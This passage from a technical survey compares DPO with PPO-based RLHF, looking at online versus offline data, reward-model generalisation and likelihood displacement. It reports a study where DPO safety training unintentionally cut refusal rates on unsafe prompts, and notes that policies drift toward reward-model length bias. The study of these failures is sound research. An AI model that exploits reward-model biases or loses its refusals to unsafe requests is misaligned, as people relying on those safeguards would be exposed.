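DPO's loss covers only the answers in the comparisons, so it reaches its minimum once E's probability is zero, even if most of the remaining probability goes to F. PPO would sample F during training and incur an infinite KL penalty, because the reference model never gives that answer. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can find also minimises DPO's loss, as do some policies that PPO would never produce.

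Real language models give every answer some probability, but the argument still holds if the reference model gives F a small one. If that probability is 0.001, DPO's policy in the table has a KL divergence of about 6.0, compared with 0.7 for a policy that always answers D. The KL penalty in PPO therefore still strongly discourages F, provided the reward model doesn't overrate it. At β = 0.1, the best policy would give F and D equal probability if the reward model wrongly scored F 0.62 above D.

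Xu and colleagues also used both algorithms to train tiny networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of some answers missing from the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated missing answers too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the three-answer example assumes noiseless preferences and arbitrarily large errors in the rewards that DPO learns. They prove a similar result without those assumptions, in terms of coverage, which is how well the data represent the answers a policy might give. For DPO to be sure of finding the best policy, there must be a number C such that, for every possible policy π and every answer,

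π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

This means the model that wrote the training answers must have a reasonable chance of writing every possible answer. Language models can't meet this requirement, because there are so many possible answers that some must have a reference probability close to zero. Online RLHF needs the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. It can stay within that limit because it measures the divergence on its own samples.

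The theorem concerns guarantees, and DPO often works without a guarantee. Song and colleagues concede that even the weaker bound can be very large. They also argue that moving probability to unseen answers is sometimes good, because a network that generalises well may move it to answers better than any in the dataset.

Their algorithm, HyPO, tests part of the mechanism. It applies DPO's loss to the old pairs and samples new answers only to calculate a KL penalty, so nothing has to judge them. HyPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and on Reddit summaries, where it also stayed closer to the reference model. Fresh samples can evidently help even when they are used only to keep the model close to the reference, although online methods also use them to find better answers.

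### What the first controlled tests ruled out

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies online and offline with the same loss, IPO. In place of human raters, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel four public datasets and later to evaluate the trained policies. They trained the offline policy, which had 770 million parameters, directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they first trained a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, on those pairs and then used it to label the policy's new answers.

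Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The lead was large on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data and smaller on the other two datasets. Uneven tuning is unlikely to be the reason, because the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. They then tested five other explanations:

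| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers a wider range of answers | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The offline answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
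| The separate preference model ranks answers more accurately than the policy can | Compare policies' ranking accuracy with their win rates | The separate model was more accurate, but more accurate offline policies did not write better answers |
| Losses that compare two answers are at fault | Use SFT on the better answer of each pair instead | The gap remained on two of three datasets |
| Larger models would close the gap | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly and did not close |

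The shuffling test is the most informative. Offline training on the saved pairs in their original order repeats the online run. Shuffling the pairs keeps every answer and label but removes most of the benefit. A policy can therefore train on all the good answers that an online run found and still fail to learn them, because the pairs no longer match what it is generating at that point in training. The match doesn't have to be exact, since light shuffling did no harm.

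This result may be weaker for today's models. As the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, training on shuffled pairs came much closer to matching online training on two of three datasets. With SFT on the better answers, the shuffled pairs did about as well as online training even at the smallest size. Coverage alone may therefore explain more of the gap in some settings than it did in the main experiment.

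Tang and colleagues also varied which models wrote the offline pairs. Training worked best when the SFT model, the policy's starting point, had written at least one of the two answers. When one answer came from an early online policy and the other from a later one, the two differed clearly in quality, but training on them improved the policy little.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested when fresh samples matter. In one task the reward favoured very short answers, which the reference model rarely wrote, and in another it favoured answers of average length, which the model wrote often. The researchers trained with PPO and varied how many answers the policy generated at once, from 64 to 256. Each update used 64 answers, so with larger batches the later updates relied on older samples.

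Fresher samples led to faster learning and better results when the reward favoured short answers, but made little difference when it favoured answers of average length. In the toy case, C is like the short answers, because it is the best answer and the reference model gives it only 10% of the time. If A were the best answer, an old dataset would already contain plenty of examples of it.

The loss also mattered. Even without fresh samples, DPO, which lowers the probability of rejected answers, beat methods that only imitate good answers. Again, the advantage appeared mainly when the best answers were rare under the reference model. DPO trained on fresh samples did best on the short-answer task, ahead of PPO. These findings are evidence against the claim that online methods win regardless of the loss. Using fresh samples and training against bad answers appear to help separately.

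### How fresh the samples must be

Tang's and Tajwar's experiments mostly used small models or artificial rewards. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes a cleaner test on a modern model. The researchers, most of them at Meta, started with two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one copy on answers generated by the other, and after every s updates they gave the generating copy the trained copy's current parameters. Training is online when s = 1 and offline when the generating copy is never updated.

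The runs on open-ended requests used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the same reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers in all of them. GRPO used the scores directly, while DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and DPO paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one.

The AlpacaEval 2 column shows length-controlled win rates with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and the Arena-Hard column shows scores with GPT-4o as judge:

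| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | not run | not run | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
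| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

(The paper's own table seems to have the headings of two other columns swapped, AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o and Arena-Hard with GPT-4 Turbo, to judge by its other results. The columns above are not affected.)

Offline DPO improved only about half as much as online DPO on Math500, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. This is unusually good evidence that fresh samples help on open-ended requests, because both methods used the same loss, reward model, fixed reference model and starting model. Even the offline answers came from the starting model, so the main difference was that online DPO sampled new answers as the policy changed.

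The mathematics comparison isolates the effect of fresh samples slightly less well, because semi-online and online DPO also updated the reference model along with the copy that generates responses. Offline DPO kept the original reference model, which constrained the policy more.

GRPO and online DPO use very different losses but got similar results in mathematics. On open-ended requests, online DPO led by 8 points on AlpacaEval 2, while GRPO led by 4 on Arena-Hard. Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one made no substantial difference, and neither did adding GRPO's loss to DPO's. Using fresh rather than old samples seems to matter much more than which of these losses is used on the fresh ones.

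The semi-online results suggest that the policy doesn't need new answers at every step. In mathematics, it could train on answers up to 100 updates (6,400 prompts) old without losing accuracy. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm. A developer can therefore have many machines generate answers in parallel while another group trains the model, and get most of the benefit of online training without making the two groups wait for each other after every update.

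The answers can become too old. On open-ended requests, s = 100 made training too unstable. A full pass over the 1,000 prompts took only about 32 updates, so the policy would have trained on the same answers roughly three times before getting new ones. With s = 10, it nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but scored 7 points lower on Arena-Hard, well outside the margin of error. The right interval probably depends on how quickly the policy changes and how often it sees the same answers.

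Fresh samples also help only with what the reward measures. Online DPO on open-ended requests lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both kinds of prompts raised it to 57.3 and slightly improved the open-ended results. Because Athene-RM-8B gave longer answers higher rewards, the policy's answers grew longer during online training. The researchers chose their final models by length-adjusted reward, but some of the improvement on open-ended requests may still reflect the reward model's biases.

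### Old data that works well

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference pairs from other models can work very well, which suggests that a policy can improve a lot without training on its own answers. The researchers trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B with DPO on pairs generated by weak Qwen or Llama models. The official Tülu 3 recipe had used strong models to help produce much better chosen answers.

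With chosen answers from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, the new model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official DPO model. With chosen answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the GSM8K score rose by 5.5 points. That Llama model was worse than the Tülu model at GSM8K, so the policy can't have learned this by copying the chosen answers. According to the paper, the policy learns from the difference in quality between the two answers, so it can learn how to improve even when both are worse than its own. The developers of Olmo 3 later built preference data on this idea.

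These results weaken the case that offline training works well only with strong answers or answers sampled from the policy itself. But both datasets were offline, so the results don't show that fresh samples are unnecessary. Online training from the same model might have scored higher than training on either dataset.

They also seem to conflict with Tang and colleagues' tests, in which a difference in quality was not enough. One possible reason is how much the answers in the pairs differed from the policy's own. Tang and colleagues' pairs came from online policies that had moved away from the SFT model, and their 770-million-parameter policy may not have been able to use them. A competent 3-billion-parameter assistant's answers may be similar enough to an 8-billion-parameter policy's own for the policy to learn from them. Neither paper measured this on the other's data, so the explanation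 is a guess.

### Attempts to close the gap offline

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tried to get the benefits of iterative training from a fixed dataset. They argue that earlier work gave fresh samples too much of the credit for those benefits. Iterative DPO also trains a separate preference model, which offline DPO lacks. In their experiments, this model picked the best and worst of several answers more accurately than a DPO policy's implicit reward did, although both had learned from the same comparisons.

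Their method, DP3O, trains the separate model on the old pairs and then uses its predictions to soften DPO's labels. Ordinary DPO treats the chosen answer as the winner with probability 1. DP3O replaces this with

target = α + (1 − α) · p

where p is the separate model's estimate that the chosen answer is better, and α sets how much weight the original label keeps. If p is 0.7 and α is 0.5, the target is 0.85. Training then stops widening the implicit reward gap at about 1.7, instead of pushing it towards infinity. The policy never has to write new answers.

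The main test used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic's dialogues, with a larger reward model as judge. The win rate is the average of two comparisons, one with the SFT model's answers and one with the dataset's chosen answers:

| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, after three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

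The paper calls DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, but by these figures it closed only half the gap, which suggests that the separate model accounts for part of iterative DPO's advantage. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O beat DPO by 2.5 points with Mistral 7B and 1.1 with Llama 3 8B. The paper takes most of its baselines from Meng and colleagues' comparison but leaves out SimPO, whose scores there were higher than DP3O's with both models.

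Iterative DPO was much more sensitive to bad labels than DP3O. With 30% of the labels flipped, its win rate fell to 54.4%, below DP3O's 59.6%. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3% and got worse with each round, while DP3O scored 39.9%. Iterative DPO probably did worse because each round trained the policy on more of the preference model's mistakes.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) uses the starting model's own answers in a simpler way. Before training, this reference model writes one answer to each prompt by picking the most likely token at every step. DPO then trains on the existing preference pairs, with an added penalty that makes the reference model's answer less likely. The penalty applies only while the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one.

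This raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from DPO's 41.8% to 46.4% with Llama 3 8B and from 66.9% to 78.2% with Gemma 2 9B. SimPO scored 44.0% and 73.1%. Sun reports the best settings from a search ranked by the same benchmark, so the gains may be overstated. With Llama, the fifth-best setting scored below SimPO. There was also no online baseline, so we can't tell how much of the gap the method closes. The penalty lowers the probability of the stored answer without checking whether it is bad.

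### Can the findings be reconciled?

Most of these results can be reconciled if the claim about fresh samples is narrowed. The Meta experiments show that keeping the answers close to the current policy can bring a large improvement even with the same loss and reward model. A separate reward model can't explain that improvement, because offline DPO's labels also came from one. In DP3O's comparison, offline DPO had only the raw labels, and adding a separate model closed half the gap without any fresh samples. Both causes can contribute, and how much each contributes will depend on what the offline baseline already includes.

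Delta Learning fits as well, because offline pairs and fresh samples can solve different problems. In their survey of post-training, Zhao and colleagues distinguish outside data, which can add new behaviour, from the model's own samples, which correct existing behaviour. A model that has only been through SFT may learn a lot from any clear contrast between better and worse answers. As it improves, a fixed set of pairs covers fewer of the mistakes it still makes, so new samples become more valuable.

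This account is plausible but incomplete. It doesn't predict how different an outside pair can be from the policy's own answers before it stops helping, and Delta Learning and Tang and colleagues' results differ on this point. A direct test would train one copy of the same SFT model on Delta Learning's pairs and another on fresh samples, then continue training the first copy on fresh samples to see how much more it improved.

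## Does a separate reward model learn something a direct loss cannot?

A reward model can lose information from the comparisons it was trained on, but neither it nor fresh samples can add any. Yet methods that use both often beat offline DPO on the same data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examined six possible explanations in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

Under ideal conditions, training a separate reward model provably gains nothing. RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, however few comparisons there are, if the reward model can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the policy's implicit reward, the policy can represent the optimum, and training finds it. Real training comes fairly close to the first condition, because the reward model and the policy often differ only in the last layer.

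### Looking for the source of the advantage

Swamy and colleagues ran experiments with Pythia models and human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained one policy with offline DPO and fitted a reward model to the same comparisons. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per post and kept the same loss and settings. GPT-4o rated the online policy's summaries above the offline policy's. A round of online DPO also improved the offline policy without new human labels. A second pass of offline DPO did not match that improvement.

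Because the loss and settings are shared, a better optimiser or a better restraint on the policy is unlikely to explain the gap. Swamy and colleagues also tested whether extra samples make a good policy easier to find. They nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, and the win rate barely changed. This test varied the number of samples, not their freshness, so it does not contradict the evidence that fresh samples help.

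Another possibility was that reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons cover summaries from many models, so the researchers replaced them with pairs from the SFT model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO starting from the SFT model then only matched offline DPO, which suggests that unfamiliar answers had caused part of the original gap. But a round of online DPO after offline DPO still improved the results.

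The reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately than a policy trained to rank answers by their log-probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward was the least accurate. The order was the same when each had to pick the best of many new summaries. These results don't explain why the reward model did better, since all three had learned from the same data.

### When judging is easier than writing

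Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. In their maze analogy, a model can learn from a few successful routes that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce such routes it needs to know the right turn at every junction.

If a simple rule explains the raters' choices, a reward model may learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best under some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. On this account, the reward model narrows the search without adding information.

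Summaries seem to fit the description. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries about as well as one of the policy's size, and a much larger one did no better. Swamy and colleagues then predicted that the advantage would vanish on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, and tried two:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens to choose, writing becomes nearly as simple as judging. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most.
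- **Word overlap.** The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary reappears in the same order. A perfect judge would need to know the human summary, and a model that knew it could simply write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

Both predictions came true, which is good support for the hypothesis, but neither test isolates the cause. The reward model may have learned the overlap score badly because it never saw the human summary as an input, and a bad reward model would not help whichever explanation is right. Two-word summaries may also leave little room for improvement.

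Under the hypothesis, the advantage should also disappear with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then determine the right policy directly. In the experiments, online DPO led by about 10 to 12 points whether it used a small fraction of the dataset or all of it. Swamy and colleagues infer that summarisation would need far more data than they had for the gap to close.

### How DPO can reverse a preference

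DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what happens when it cannot. DPO then settles for the closest fit to the raters' verdicts that the policy can express:

minimise over policies: Σ n(y, y′) · KL( true P(y beats y′) ‖ P(y beats y′) under the implicit reward )

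The sum runs over pairs of answers, and n(y, y′) is the number of times a pair appears in the data. If the policy can fit every pair, all the terms can reach zero at once and the counts do not matter. If it cannot, improving the fit on one pair worsens it on another, and minimizing the sum favors the pairs that appear most often.

Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the same gaps as between the answers about the blue sky. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities in the ratio 1 : e^θ : e^(−θ). Raising θ makes B more likely and C less likely, so no value of θ makes both more likely than A.

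Suppose 90% of the comparisons are between B and A, and 5% each are between C and A and between C and B. Raters prefer the better answer exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Most of the data then favour raising B above A, which the policy can do only by lowering C. At β = 1, the results are:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
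| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| DPO, 90% of pairs B against A | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.42 |

With the lopsided data, DPO makes the best answer the least likely and ends up worse than the reference model. More labels in the same proportions would not help. The reference model gives all three answers equal probability, so poor coverage does not explain the failure. A reward model that can score each answer separately would recover the correct reward gaps between them from either dataset, and RLHF would then find the best available value of θ.

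*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes a further condition, that the best RLHF policy must give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This can fail if the reference model gives the rejected answer a much higher probability, as it does with B (rejected) and C (chosen) in the original toy case. But DPO and RLHF have the same solution in that case, so the problem lies in the objective they share.

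### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the dataset an extra trainable number, δ:

loss = −log σ( implicit reward of y_w − implicit reward of y_l + δ_w − δ_l ) + λ · ‖ average of δ · ∇ log π_ref ‖²

The added numbers can account for verdicts that the policy cannot express. Without a limit, they could account for every verdict, and the policy would learn nothing. The second term, weighted by λ, therefore restricts them to adjustments that would leave RLHF's best policy at least approximately unchanged.

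In the example, this means B and C must have the same δ, with A's set to zero. Setting the shared δ to 1.5 and θ to −0.5 puts B ahead of A by −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 and C ahead of A by 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, which are the true gaps. This fits every pair perfectly, so the counts no longer matter. The policy gives C a probability of 0.51 and has an average reward of 1.20, better than DPO with either dataset but below RLHF's 1.42. The approximation behind AuxDPO is accurate only when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model.

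Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO on three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. AuxDPO models were better at ranking correct or preferred answers above others in all 12 comparisons. They also measured Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

| Training data | Before | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
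| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

The gains over DPO are large, but the main results include no RLHF model, so it is unclear how closely AuxDPO approaches its target. The main results also don't cover the quality of open-ended answers. The penalty uses the dataset's answers in place of the reference model's own, which is a rough approximation for UltraFeedback because other models wrote its answers.

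### Which model is the poorer fit?

Gopalan and colleagues' argument for RLHF takes an accurate reward model for granted. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, allowed for errors in either model. They assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judged each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
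|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO reaches it, and RLHF may fall short |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO may fall short | Either can win |

DPO has a clear advantage in the top right case, where the reward model cannot represent what raters value. Reinforcement learning then optimises the wrong target, however capable the policy is, while DPO avoids the problem by fitting the raters' verdicts directly. Developers risk this when they use a small reward model or train only a few of its layers. RLHF has an equally clear advantage in the bottom left case, where the reward is simple but the policy is small or mostly frozen. Even online DPO with a specially designed sampling rule may not match RLHF in that case.

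If neither model is adequate but both can represent the same reward functions, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, so a separate reward model offers no advantage. Online DPO can beat both, but in this theory it receives true preference labels for its new answers, while RLHF must rely on its original reward model.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, using another model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. They made the policy weaker by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model weaker by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than DPO when the reward was perfect and the policy was weak, but DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was also weak.

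They also cite the DPO paper's film-review task as a case where a weak reward model limited PPO's performance. The weak reward model can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the true reward.

Shi and colleagues expect a policy to fit less well than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores only finished answers, while a policy has to reflect, at each token, the value of everything that might follow. That value depends on the reference model's behaviour as well as the reward. InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than its largest policy, which seems to favour DPO, but size alone does not settle which model fits worse.

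### Learning from fewer comparisons

The policy's harder target can also require more data. Suppose a model describes answers with d features, but raters care about only k of them. Shi and colleagues proved that, with n comparisons, a reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, k log d is about 69, so ignoring constants, the reward model needs about a fourteenth as many comparisons for the same error.

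DPO loses this advantage because the value of an early token includes the expected value of later ones, so it depends on features that the reward does not use. The proof covers only two-token answers. The k log d / n rate also requires a search for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are many to choose from. A practical alternative has a guaranteed error proportional to √(k log d / n), which is too weak to prove an advantage over DPO in the range where the paper proves a lower bound on DPO's error.

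The experiments are consistent with the general idea. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once as a reward model and once with DPO, and the reward model learned more from small datasets than the DPO model did.

### How well implicit rewards judge new answers

A more direct test is to train a separate reward model and an implicit one on the same preference pairs, then compare their accuracy on new pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using Gemma and Mistral models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset. On other datasets, the separate reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons, although the implicit reward was only 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

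The difference also affected training. Two further rounds of iterative DPO raised a Gemma 2B model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 10.1% to 13.9% with pairs chosen by a separate reward model, and to 11.1% with pairs chosen by the implicit reward.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a more mixed pattern. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each judge ranked the better answer first:

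| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
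| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward was clearly better at judging mathematics and code after training on UltraFeedback, so it does not always generalise worse. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this result. The result need not contradict the findings of Lin and colleagues, whose main tests covered chat, summaries and question answering.

Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit reward's weakness to its dependence on specific wording. Updating a separate reward model raises the scores of answers whose internal representations resemble the chosen answer's, and these representations tend to reflect meaning. Updating an implicit reward changes the probabilities of particular tokens, so it may not raise the score of an answer that makes the same point in different words. The researchers trained models to prefer four phrases of agreement to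 four of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The separate reward models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly, much worse than guessing. The experiment used only eight training phrases, so it illustrates the mechanism in an extreme case.

These findings also challenge part of Swamy and colleagues' explanation. If implicit rewards are inaccurate because the policy must also learn to write good answers, they should fail on tasks where writing an answer is much harder than checking one. Razin and colleagues tested a task of this kind, in which the policy must find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one in a large network is probably very hard. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the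 separate reward model, even though the policy produced no correct routes.

This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a correct answer can gain a lead of 1 if its probability rises by a factor of about 22,000. If the reference model gives that answer once in 10²⁰ attempts, the policy will still almost never give it. The difficulty of writing correct answers therefore does not explain why implicit rewards are less accurate. As Razin and colleagues acknowledge, it could still explain why DPO policies write worse answers than RLHF policies.

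An implicit reward may also be more flexible than a separate reward model, and therefore more likely to fit raters' mistakes. In their work on DP3O, Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped preference labels and trained both with the same settings. The implicit reward memorised the random labels, while the separate reward model stayed at chance. With different settings, though, the reward model might have memorised them too.

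### How far the theorems reach large models

An 8-billion-parameter model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so no real policy can represent every distribution over them. But a typical dataset contains far fewer comparisons than the model has parameters, and the model can fit nearly all of them, as Zephyr did. Unlike the one-parameter policy, a policy that can fit every pair does not have to fit some pairs worse to fit others better. The mix of pairs can still affect the probabilities it gives new answers, but that depends on how the network generalises and when training stops, which Gopalan and colleagues' theorem does not cover. Their analysis also assumes a large β, while tuned values for DPO are often 0.1 or lower.

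Shi and colleagues argue that limited data has much the same effect as a limited model, because a reward model trained on too few comparisons will be wrong even if its network could represent the true reward. Their framework is therefore relevant to large models. But it is hard to use for prediction, because developers cannot observe the true reward and so can't know in advance whether the reward model or the policy will be further from its target.

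Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis also depends on large networks learning simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. Many experiments support this assumption, but nobody has measured how complex the reward and the best policy are for a real assistant.

Some evidence suggests that the gap between judging and writing remains useful as models grow. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses pairwise judgments to train models on tasks without checkable answers. The trained model's win rate against its starting model rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. However, the test did not include a direct method trained on the same judgments, and such a method might also have improved with size.

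## How each method breaks down in training

DPO's reputation for stability is partly deserved, since its loss usually falls smoothly and it has no critic that could fail. But the loss can keep falling while the policy gets worse, just as the reward can keep rising in a PPO run that has already failed. The two methods mostly fail for different reasons, although some symptoms are similar.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

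Likelihood displacement is possible because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected answers a probability of 0.10 each, and β is 0.1. Here are two ways the policy could change:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| Displaced policy | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.616 |
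| Intended policy | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.616 |

The loss is the same for both policies because each makes the chosen answer five times as likely as the rejected one. But in the displaced policy, the chosen answer has lost half its probability, and 0.14 of the total probability has moved to answers nobody rated.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that displacement can happen even with a single training pair. They used DPO to train models on one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one-word answers. These are averages over ten prompts:

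| Model | Training preference | Chosen word's probability, start and lowest point | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

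The first case is harmless, because "yes" means the same with or without a capital letter. In the other three, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

The cause is how language models represent words. Each token has a vector, and the model scores the token by taking the dot product of this vector and its current internal state. A DPO update on a one-token pair moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is chosen over "Never", and the tokens have these invented vectors, in which the first number represents agreement: "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1 + 1 = 0, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +2. "No" is now further ahead of "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most, because the two refusals share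 most of their meaning and the subtraction removes it.

For longer answers, the similarity between the model's internal states as it processes the chosen and rejected answers also matters. Razin and colleagues scored each pair on this similarity and trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits separating the two answers, which had earlier been suggested as a predictor, did not predict displacement.

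Training on one pair can also affect others. In experiments in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an update on one pair also raised the probability of answers similar to the chosen one. In a large dataset, one of these similar answers may be the rejected answer in another pair.

### How safety training reduced refusals

In Razin and colleagues' most worrying result, using DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. They started with versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B that already refused most of the time. Each model generated two answers to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers treated refusals as the better answers and used a reward model to break ties. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's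 from 80.5% to 54.8%.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training therefore mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, as with "No" and "Never", and compliant answers became more likely. The models had written these answers themselves, so using on-policy data does not prevent the problem. Replacing DPO's loss with IPO's also failed to prevent displacement in the one-word experiments, because IPO still trains on the gap between the two answers, though with a finite target.

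The most effective remedy was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, which raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Discarding 85% of the data may be acceptable for a narrow task like refusing, but it would hurt general training. Training on human-labelled answers from a varied set of models also avoided the problem.

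Another remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen answer, −log π(y_w | x), to DPO's loss. In the worked case, this term is 2.30 for the reference model, 3.00 for the displaced policy and 1.90 for the intended one. If the term's weight is above about 0.11, the displaced policy has a higher total loss than the reference model. Adding the term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusals more.

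### When displacement is harmless

Many successful DPO models show displacement, and some of it is expected. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that SFT often trains the reference model on the chosen answers, so these resemble its own samples. A policy that moves away from the reference model has to give that model's typical samples a lower average log-probability. In their experiments, the win rate at first improved as the chosen answers became less likely, and fell only with further training.

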